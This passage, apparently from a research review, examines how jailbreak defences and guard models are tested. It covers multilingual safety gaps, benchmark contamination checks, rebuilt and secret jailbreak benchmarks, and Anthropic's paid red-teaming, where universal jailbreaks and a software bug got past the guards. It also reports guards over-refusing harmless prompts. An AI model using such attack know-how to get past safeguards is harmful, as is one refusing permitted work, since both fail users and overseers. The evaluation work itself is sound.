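A direct test would not be difficult. A researcher could train two versions of a small multilingual guard, one with MultiJail's 315 English prompts and the other with 315 different harmful prompts to keep the amount of training equal, and then run both in all ten languages. The difference between the versions would be *x* in English and *y* in each of the other languages.

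Developers rarely publish anything that would show whether a model already in use was trained on test data in another language. Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that only three reported any contamination testing. None of the three had looked for leaks between languages.

### Other reasons for a language gap

A defence can do worse in translation for several reasons unrelated to overlap. One is a shortage of safety training data in the language, but adding such data doesn't always help. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained a detector of harmful prompts on ten languages, with 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples in each. The average AUC on a multilingual test fell by 0.006 across four model families, with a rise of 0.033 for Mistral and falls for the other three. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*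 gives a different explanation, which is that the model represents a request as harmful but fails to act on that.

A model's weak ability in a language can lower or raise its apparent risk. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) ran 100 HarmBench behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B in English and five other languages. It left out the copyright behaviours because the model would reproduce song lyrics in English but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba, which made it look safer in Yoruba. On the other 75 behaviours, the model gave no unsafe responses in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, a rate of 9.3% across those five. These small numbers leave some doubt about individual languages. Tagalog had five unsafe responses to English's none, and an exact McNemar's test on that difference gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

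The judge can also create or hide a gap. That study's judge was Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small model that did poorly on MultiJail in the *BabelSafe* comparison. If it handles Yoruba badly, it may miss harmful answers. Tests of an input guard avoid this problem because they measure the guard's own verdict on each prompt.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that, for the prompts in MultiJail and another multilingual set, XSafety, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in its measure of the language effect. It also found 22 model configurations that were least safe in English. For these configurations, *g* is negative, and the ordinary effect of language could cancel out a real effect of overlap. A tester who saw equal scores in English and Bengali might then wrongly conclude that overlap had no effect, which is another reason to include new prompts.

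Even an accurate translation may not resemble what speakers of the language would write. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the English-centred names and institutions in translated prompts with local ones. This raised the attack success rate for Apertus-8B in every language they show, but lowered it in most languages for the other models. The translators of old and new prompts should therefore follow the same rule about local references, or researchers could mistake a difference in style for an effect of overlap.

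A high detection rate on translated prompts can be misleading too, because a defence may flag prompts just for being in an unfamiliar language. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, a second model refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language. But it refused 6.4% of safe XSTest prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Testers also need harmless prompts in each language to detect this problem.

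The table sets out how to read the four possible results on old, public prompts. "High" and "low" refer to the detection rate.

| English | Translation | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The defence blocks these requests in both languages | That it never trained on them, since the benefit of exposure may carry over; or that it is selective, unless the false positive rate is also low |
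| High | Low | There is a language gap | That overlap caused it, unless new prompts translated in the same way fall by clearly less |
| Low | High | The defence does not rely on the English wording | That it understands the translation, since it may block the language itself or have trained on the translated prompts |
| Low | Low | The defence misses many of these requests in both languages, so any exposure did not produce a high score | That the prompts were absent from its training data |

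## Checking for overlap in the training text or in the model's behaviour

Release dates and translations give only indirect evidence of overlap. If a developer publishes the training data, a tester can search it for the benchmark's prompts. Otherwise the tester has to look for traces that training left in the model's behaviour, which is much less reliable.

### Searching for shared words

The simplest search looks for runs of consecutive words, known as n-grams, where *n* is the number of words. The tester removes capitals and punctuation, cuts each test prompt into all its runs of *n* words, and counts a match if any of them appears in the training data. The choice of *n* matters a lot, as the earlier question about baking a lemon cake without an oven shows:

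| Training prompt | Longest run of words shared with the test prompt |
|---|---|
| The same text | 10 |
| Near copy | 8 |
| Paraphrase | 2 |
| Translation | 0 |
| Different prompt from the same source | 3 |

A search with *n* = 8 finds the same text and the near copy. With *n* = 3 it also flags the question about carrot cake, because it too begins "How do I", but the search still misses the paraphrase. Finding the paraphrase takes *n* = 2, which would also flag a large part of all English text. The search doesn't find the translation at any setting.

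Checking jailbreak prompts for overlap requires two searches, one for the request and one for the template around it. Otherwise, a rule that compares whole prompts can treat two different requests in the same long template as near copies.

### Searching for similar meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. For each test prompt, the tester finds the most similar training prompt, called its nearest neighbour. This search can find paraphrases, and translations if the embedding model handles both languages. But two different requests on the same subject can also score high, so the tester has to choose a similarity threshold.

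*StepGuard* contains a detailed audit of this kind. Its guard model checks the actions of AI agents before they happen, and its tests are agent benchmarks rather than jailbreak benchmarks. The researchers compared five test sets with the guard's 3,000 fine-tuning examples. They compared the users' instructions and the descriptions of the agents' tools separately. The table shows the share of test examples with a neighbour at or above each threshold:

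| Test set | Instructions, 0.90 | Instructions, 0.80 | Tool descriptions, 0.90 | Tool descriptions, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 0% | 3.5% | 15.3% | 98.9% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 0% | 16.3% | 9.4% | 100% |
| ATBench | 0.3% | 22.7% | 19.9% | 98.9% |
| R-Judge | 0% | 3.0% | 25.1% | 83.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 22.1% |

An overlap figure means little without its similarity threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, almost all the instructions look new, but at 0.80 more than a fifth of those in ATBench have a neighbour in the training data. For tool descriptions, the same change raises the overlap for TS-Bench-Harm from 9.4% to 100%.

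The audit also measures how similar the training examples are to one another, which provides a useful baseline. On average, a training instruction had a similarity of 0.78 to its nearest neighbour in the fine-tuning set. For test instructions, the average ranged from 0.64 to 0.74, depending on the test set. A threshold of 0.80 is therefore only slightly above the usual similarity between different examples in this data, and many of the matches are probably just requests on similar subjects. Similarity scales differ between embedding models, so testers should recalculate this baseline for the model they use and read some of the pairs near the threshold.

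### Retraining without the matches

A similarity search can show that a training example resembles a test prompt, but not that the guard gained anything from it. The direct way to measure any gain is to train the guard twice, as described earlier, once with the matching examples and once without them.

*StepGuard* did this for the tool descriptions. It removed every fine-tuning example with a tool whose description had a similarity above 0.90 to that of a benchmark tool, which left 2,814 of the 3,000 examples. It then trained one model on the full set and another on the filtered set, with the same starting point and settings.

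| Test set | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | F1, all data | F1, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 91.3% | 94.3% | 86.8% | 91.0% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 73.8% | 71.4% | 78.2% | 74.6% |
| ATBench | 64.1% | 67.2% | 69.9% | 68.3% |
| R-Judge | 87.4% | 90.6% | 88.5% | 90.6% |
| Average | 79.2% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 81.1% |

The researchers conclude that overlap in tool descriptions is unlikely to be the main reason for the guard's performance. That seems fair, but the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. They trained each version only once, and chance differences between training runs could be as large as these changes. The filter also kept all tools with similarities between 0.80 and 0.90. And the experiment did not cover the final guard's further stage of training on 4,000 other examples.

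Changing a detector's reference data can also greatly affect its results. *Beyond AUROC* tested a detector called MTK, which compares a model's internal response to a prompt with its responses to 1,600 reference prompts. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts in the style of one jailbreak, SAA, none of which appeared in the test. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%. When they added ordinary harmful prompts instead, detection stayed at 0.2%.

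Sharing a source had this effect without any copying of test prompts, but it didn't always help. On Mistral, the SAA references did not improve detection of SAA, and average detection of eleven other jailbreaks fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Ordinary replacements lowered that average only to 41.7%. Familiar training data doesn't always raise a score, which is another reason to measure the effect instead of inferring it from a count of matches.

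### An audit across datasets

In an appendix to *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin searched his collection for prompts that appear in more than one dataset. The harmless duplicates mentioned earlier were things like common instructions and email headers.

He also found that prompts from the same dataset had an average text similarity of 0.635, against 0.545 for prompts from different datasets. This fits his finding that a classifier can recognise which dataset a prompt came from. But an average over many pairs can hide a few near copies, so it can't replace a nearest-neighbour search.

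Leave-one-dataset-out testing does not eliminate the leakage from prompts that appear in two datasets, although the appendix states that it eliminates leakage from duplicates. When the tester leaves out one dataset, the copy in the other stays in training. Removing these duplicates would therefore probably lower the leave-one-dataset-out scores a little and widen the gap with random splits, as Fomin himself expects.

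### Dataset inference

Without the training data, a tester can only ask whether the model treats the benchmark's text as familiar. Judging a single prompt this way is unreliable, because a model may find a sentence easy to predict without having seen it. Newer methods therefore combine weak signals from many texts. One of them, dataset inference, works as follows:

1. The tester takes the suspect texts, such as a benchmark's prompts, and a comparison set of the same kind that the model can't have seen.
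2. The model calculates the probability of each token in every text. The tester turns these into several scores, such as the average probability of the least likely tokens.
3. On part of both sets, a simple classifier learns which combination of scores best separates suspect texts from comparison texts.
4. On the remaining texts, a statistical test checks whether the suspect texts look more familiar than the comparison texts.

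The result is a p-value, and a value below 0.1 counts as a sign that the model was trained on the benchmark. At that threshold, about one in ten benchmarks that the model has never seen would be flagged by chance. The conclusion also depends on the two sets differing only in whether the model has seen them.

Post-hoc dataset inference is meant to remove the need for a comparison set. The tester trains a language model to imitate the style of the suspect texts and uses it to generate artificial endings for some of them. The tester then checks whether real and artificial endings are easier to tell apart with the audited model's probabilities than from the text alone.

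### CoDeC

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a method called CoDeC that needs no comparison set at all. It tests whether an example from the dataset helps the model predict another:

1. The model reads a prompt *x*, and the tester records the average log-probability of its tokens, *L*(*x*).
2. The tester puts another prompt from the same dataset in front of *x* and records the new average, *L*(*x* | example).
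3. The tester repeats this for every prompt and counts those for which the example made the model less confident.

The score is the share of prompts for which

*L*(*x* | example) − *L*(*x*) < 0.

The example usually helps a model that wasn't trained on the dataset, because it shows the dataset's style and vocabulary. Training on the dataset already gives a model this information, and the extra text may disrupt what it has memorised. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and a score below 60% as no evidence. Scores in between are ambiguous.

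On models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% to 89.6% for three older methods. But a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the model saw the benchmark itself. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on some questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test, CoDeC also gave high scores on MMLU questions the model had not seen.

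### 201 correct answers out of 335

In June 2026, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested all three methods under more realistic conditions. They used 25 models, and 335 outcomes where they knew whether the model had trained on the data. The methods were right in 201 cases, or 60%. Adding up the paper's results by method gives:

| Method | Correct | Total | Share correct |
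|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 | 144 | 73% |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 | 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 | 144 | 49% |
| All three | 201 | 335 | 60% |

The totals include CoDeC's inconclusive results as errors, which partly explains its low share. Even so, the results are poor, since a method that always answered "not trained" would have been right in about 220 of the 335 cases.

Dataset inference can fail when the two sets of texts it compares differ from each other. OLMo 2's training data included the training questions of GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but not those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. Dataset inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks in all three sizes of the model, so it was wrong about MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues had used each benchmark's own test questions for comparison, and they suggest that these differ from the training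 questions in difficulty or style. If so, the method detected that difference, not whether the model had been trained on the questions. Comparing Young's public jailbreak prompts with the new ones would have the same problem.

The other cause is a lack of text, which especially affects post-hoc dataset inference. With 2,000 texts per dataset, a classifier could recognise the artificial endings from the text alone, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. When the endings came from a generator trained on nearly all the data, the AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

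CoDeC failed because it can't distinguish two parts of the same dataset. On four text collections, it always flagged both the part the models had trained on and the part held back for testing. This is consistent with its excellent earlier results, because the unseen data in those tests came from different sources. CoDeC seems to detect familiarity with a source, and it can't show whether the model saw the test prompts themselves.

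Zarzecki and colleagues ran the methods mostly with default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They conclude that these methods can't yet replace open records of the training data.

### How much overlap a test can detect

A negative result may mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test was too weak to detect contamination. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, August 2026) gives a way to estimate which.

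Suppose the model saw a share *α* of a benchmark's *m* prompts. The tester gives each prompt a familiarity score and compares the average with that of unseen prompts. Let *e* be the strength of the signal, meaning the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen prompts, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. The overlap then moves the benchmark's average by *α* × *e* × √*m* standard errors. To detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the shift has to be about 2.486 standard errors. The smallest detectable share is therefore roughly

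*α* = 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*).

For JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours, MultiJail's 315 prompts per language and a set of 1,000 prompts, the formula gives:

| Strength of signal, *e* | 100 prompts | 315 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 28% | 16% |
| 1 | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 7% | 4% |

Shihab and colleagues measured *e* on small models that had trained on each text four times. It ranged from 1.2 to 4.6 for Wikipedia passages but was only about 0.5 for questions from SQuAD, another reading test. Jailbreak benchmarks consist mostly of short requests, so the SQuAD figure may be the better guide. With *e* at about 0.5, half of JailbreakBench could be in the training data before the test would reliably detect the overlap.

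The overlaps described earlier are mostly too small to detect. A guard trained on all of AdvBench would have seen at least 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours, and detecting an 18% overlap requires a signal of about 1.4. If Reflex-Guard's developers chose their training prompts at random, they would have included about 24 of MultiJail's 315 English originals, and detecting that 7.6% overlap requires a signal of about 1.8. Only an extreme case, such as a guard trained on all 300 of MultiJail's borrowed originals, would be easy to find.

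These figures are optimistic, partly because they assume that the tester knows the average score of unseen prompts exactly. If the tester has to estimate it from 100 new prompts, the smallest detectable share of JailbreakBench at *e* = 1 rises from 25% to 35%. The formula also recommended too few prompts to reach the intended 80% in all nine trials that passed the paper's checks. In the eight trials where the researchers could compare the recommended number with the number needed, it was typically about 0.6 times as large. Most of those trials involved far fewer prompts than MultiJail has, so the error may be smaller here.

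MultiJail's translations don't solve the problem, because the formula counts independent prompts and ten versions of one request aren't independent. The benchmark's 3,150 items therefore still count as about 315.

Some kinds of overlap are easier to detect than others. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on SQuAD questions in different forms and measured how much more familiar these questions became to the model than ones it hadn't seen. Exact copies gave a signal of 1.01, paraphrases 0.70 and copies with shuffled words 0.44. Training on the answers alone gave no measurable signal. The order was the same in all five runs, but the paraphrase group contained fewer questions, so the sizes of the signals aren't directly comparable.

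### Using these methods on JailbreakBench and MultiJail

Dataset inference needs more prompts than either benchmark has. Zarzecki and colleagues used 250 texts from each set to train the classifier and at least 1,000 for the final test. JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours would not be enough to train the classifier, and MultiJail's 315 English prompts would leave only 65 for the test. Neither benchmark comes with a matching set of unseen prompts. JailbreakBench's harmless requests cannot serve as one because they are also public and differ in content from the harmful ones.

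CoDeC can work with fewer prompts, as Zawalski and colleagues found its scores fairly stable from about 100 examples. But a score of 80% on JailbreakBench would still have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true score could be in the ambiguous range. CoDeC also ignores the first ten tokens of each text, to avoid effects from the switch between the example and the prompt. The lemon cake question has about 11 tokens, so its score would depend on only the last one.

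The stored jailbreak prompts in JailbreakBench are longer, but those built on one handwritten template are nearly identical. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a dataset of nearly identical texts gets a low score even if the model trained on it, because each example makes the next one easy to predict. A low score on these prompts would therefore not show that they were absent from training.

### Guards that don't provide word probabilities

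All three methods need the probability that the model assigns to each token of the prompt. A tester can get these probabilities from a guard that is a language model with public weights, such as Llama Guard. A commercial moderation service usually returns only a label or a harm score. A guard like Reflex-Guard, which puts a simple classifier on top of an embedding, doesn't produce these probabilities because it doesn't predict tokens.

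Even with a suitable guard, the signal may be weak. Developers often train a guard to predict only the label, not the words of the prompt. The guard could therefore learn that a particular prompt is harmful without getting better at predicting its words, and a method that relies on word probabilities might then find nothing. CoDeC has a further problem with models trained heavily for chat. It gave GPT-OSS-20B a score above 99% on every dataset, because the model kept predicting the end of the text and the start of a conversation. Guards based on that model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, may well have the same problem.

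The formula from Shihab and colleagues works with any score, so a tester could use the guard's own harm score to compare public prompts with new ones. The new prompts would have to resemble the public ones closely. The tester could check this with a method from the same paper, by training a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their text alone. Its AUC should be close to 0.5. When the researchers took seen and unseen texts from different collections, the AUC was about 0.95 in all six trials, so any difference in the model's scores could have come from differences between the texts themselves.

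## Testing defences on new or unpublished prompts

Nobody can reliably prove that a public benchmark wasn't in a defence's training data, so some testers try to use prompts that the developers can't have trained on. They can repeatedly rebuild a public test, keep a test secret, or pay people to attack the defence.

### Rebuilding a public test

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automate most of the work of making a jailbreak benchmark:

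1. The tester starts with a list of behaviours. Zhang and colleagues used 200 from HarmBench.
2. Several published attacks turn each behaviour into jailbreak prompts, using a few small open models as targets.
3. The tester records how many of these models each prompt jailbreaks and keeps 500 of the most successful prompts.
4. Every other model then takes the same 500-prompt test.

When new models or attacks come out, the tester adds them and runs the program again. Running the attacks takes the most compute, and the tester does it once per version instead of once per model tested. The experiments needed only four target models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

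Zhang and colleagues judge a benchmark by four measures. Effectiveness is its average attack success rate across the tested models. Separability is the share of pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Coverage is the share of the original behaviours that appear in the benchmark, and versatility is the share for which at least one prompt succeeds, averaged over the models. These are some of the results on ten models:

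| Test set | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| WildJailbreaks, an older public set | 63.2% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| New prompts, chosen at random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| New prompts, most successful overall | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| New prompts, most successful for each behaviour | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

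The paper emphasises effectiveness, but separability matters more for comparing defences. The most effective set did worst on separability, distinguishing 32 of the 45 possible pairs of ten models, compared with 39 for the random choice and 34 for the plain requests. If nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the scores bunch together. Choosing the best prompts for each behaviour distinguished 38 pairs and covered every behaviour, so it looks like the better method.

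The ranking of models was fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the most effective set without any of its original prompts, only four of the 45 pairs of models changed order.

### How new the rebuilt prompts are

Zhang and colleagues present rebuilding the benchmark as a remedy for contamination, but their experiments don't test this. A direct test would be to train a guard model on one version of the benchmark and see whether its score also rose on the next.

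It would probably rise, because the rebuilt set uses the same 200 public behaviours and published attacks, and only the wording of each combination is new. A guard can't have memorised the exact prompts, but it may recognise the requests or the style of the attacks. The program accepts any list of behaviours, so the tester could replace those too, but somebody would have to write the new ones.

The prompts are also selected for success against models that lack the defence being tested. Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate above 60% for every tested model, yet one of their tables gives 7.0% for Llama-3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 trained to resist jailbreaks. As with JailbreakBench's stored attacks, this rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't replace red-teaming. Their benchmark also has no harmless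 requests, so it can't measure over-refusal.

### A secret test with and without attacks

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with members from industry and universities, keeps the prompts in its jailbreak benchmark secret. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a draft version, v0.5, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first full version.

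In both versions, the tester sends a system plain harmful requests and then the same requests rewritten with known attacks. The same judge labels all the responses. The main result is the "resilience gap":

resilience gap = unsafe rate with attacks − unsafe rate without attacks.

| | v0.5, October 2025 | v1.0, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text systems tested | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Plain requests | 1,200 | 264 |
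| Unsafe responses without attacks | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Unsafe responses with attacks | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Unsafe responses the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* identifies the systems in its 2025 results by number instead of name, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade under attack. The average gap was smaller in v1.0 in 2026, at 7.6 points, but this doesn't show that models have improved, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in v1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the 2025 figure, so the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero.

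Testing with and without attacks shows how much the attacks change the rate of unsafe responses. With attacks, the rate rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for requests about violent crime but fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for requests about sexual content. The figures without attacks come from small samples of 24 requests per category, each tested on eight systems, so 1.6% is three unsafe responses out of 192.

The gap between unsafe rates with and without attacks is a poor way to rank systems on its own. If a developer trains on the plain requests, the unsafe rate might fall from 10% to 2% without attacks and from 25% to 20% with them. The system would be safer in both conditions, but the gap would grow from 15 points to 18. MLCommons avoids this problem by basing its jailbreak grade on the unsafe rate under attack.

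The judge is a bigger problem because it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a set labelled by people. If it did so throughout the benchmark, a perfectly safe system would have an unsafe rate of about 38%, twice the average that MLCommons reports under attack. The labelled responses must have been harder to judge than most, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the scores. The judge may also make more mistakes on responses to attacks than on responses to plain requests, which could create or hide part of the gap.

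### Refusing anything that looks like an attack

Three large models in v1.0 (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses with attacks than without them. Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train systems to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it "even when the prompt is benign in nature". Such a system would refuse a request for a cake recipe written in the same role-play template as an attack.

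MLCommons keeps its prompts secret, but it takes its attack methods from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Developers can train on those too, which would create an overlap that secrecy can't prevent.

Maple and colleagues don't claim that this explains the three results. The models may not have understood the rewritten requests, or the judge may not have understood the answers. To find out, a tester could put harmless requests into the same attack formats and count the refusals. Version 1.0 reports no such test, though a later version may include one. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model that refuses prompts with known jailbreak features may lose little useful capability. That is plausible for strange encodings, but less so for role-play, which many people use for ordinary fiction.

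### Secrecy and outside checking

MLCommons withholds the attack prompts, the identities of the attacks, the code that applies them, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. It publishes its methods, its scoring rules, the judge's error rates and each system's overall results. It reports results for particular kinds of harm only as averages over all eight systems. MLCommons treats every release as irreversible and considers the worst harm it could realistically cause.

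This policy makes sense because published attack prompts could help people misuse models, and developers could train on them or tune a system to satisfy the judge. But the secrecy is incomplete, because all 264 requests in v1.0 come from a public practice set of about 12,000. A developer could have trained on every one in its plain form. Goel and colleagues had said that v1.0 would use hidden requests, and MLCommons plans to switch to its private set in a later version.

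Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. After running the tests, MLCommons discovered that one of the eight systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped generate the prompts for one attack. This may have made Qwen look worse than it should. MLCommons disclosed the problem and estimated that it didn't affect Qwen's grade, but readers couldn't have found the problem themselves and can't check the estimate.

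Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code, but a member is not fully independent. MLCommons could allow wider checking by publishing each set of requests, responses and verdicts, without the most dangerous material, once a new set has replaced it. Researchers could then examine the judge without spoiling the current test.

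Secret prompts are also hard to use on commercial models, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. MLCommons tested only models with public weights, partly to control who kept the prompts, so its benchmark doesn't yet cover the leading closed models.

### Paying people to attack

Anthropic has tested its defences by paying people to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guard models trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

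The participants looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

The prototype was too strict for ordinary use because it refused about 44% of normal Claude traffic. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues tested this version on artificial jailbreak prompts, including some that used methods they had kept out of the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% without the guards to 4.4% with them.

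In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system with these guards. According to its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Nobody could have predicted from the 4.4% rate whether or when this would happen.

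The public test's result is consistent with the first one's. None of the 183 people in the first test succeeded, but the true success rate among similar people could still be as high as about 1.6%. In the public test, 339 participants produced one universal jailbreak, a rate of 0.3%.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. His criticism is persuasive for attackers who need only one answer. Anthropic reasons that making such weapons takes many steps, so a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them.

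The next paper uses a measure that includes partial successes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count a jailbreak as a serious vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. They then divide the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries that participants sent:

| Defence | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
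|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two guards in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust, but the evidence for this is weaker than the rates suggest. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The final system also received an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, well under half the 2025 prototype's total.

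The result also depends on who attacks. Against the defence with two guards in sequence, participants in the paid programme found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Human testing can find faults that a fixed set of prompts would miss. One participant in the first test achieved what looked like a universal jailbreak by exploiting an error in the software around the guards. Anthropic didn't count this as a failure of the guards, although a real attacker could exploit such an error too.

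Other researchers can't easily repeat such a test, and different companies' results are hard to compare because the participants, questions and rewards differ. A result also goes out of date when the defence changes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* addresses this by continuing to pay for universal jailbreaks of the company's deployed systems.

### Why new prompts still understate the risk

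A new set of prompts can remove the effect of overlap, but it still measures how a defence handles attacks chosen in advance. Real attackers can try again after each failure. If each attempt independently had the 4.4% success rate from Anthropic's automated test, the chance of at least one success would be 36% after ten attempts and 89% after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, because some questions are harder than others and a defence that stops one prompt will probably stop similar ones. This lowers the chance of success, but attackers also learn from their failures, which raises it. These figures are for obtaining a single harmful answer, and a universal jailbreak is much harder to find.

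Averaging over attacks also hides some of the risk, because an attacker would use whatever works best. In the v1.0 results from MLCommons, attacks based on role-play and templates had an average success rate of 35.7%, while several other categories had rates between 12% and 15%. Goel and colleagues note that including weak attacks reduces the measured effect, so adding attacks that rarely succeed can make every system look safer on a benchmark.

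The tester can instead design new attacks for each defence. But then each defence faces different prompts, and a difference between their scores may reflect how hard the testers tried. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* addresses this by comparing the cost of breaking each model, though that cost still depends on the testers' skill.

### What public benchmarks still offer

Public benchmarks remain useful because they make comparisons easy. Separate research groups can run the same 100 behaviours with the same judge and compare results. A student can replay JailbreakBench's stored attacks without paying participants or signing an agreement, and a developer can repeat the test after every change to see whether an old weakness has returned.

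Anyone can also inspect a public benchmark. Golchin and Wetter found the near copies in AdvBench this way, and readers can trace most of MultiJail's prompts to Anthropic's red-team dialogues. If a secret test had similar faults, outsiders would have to rely on its owner to find and report them.
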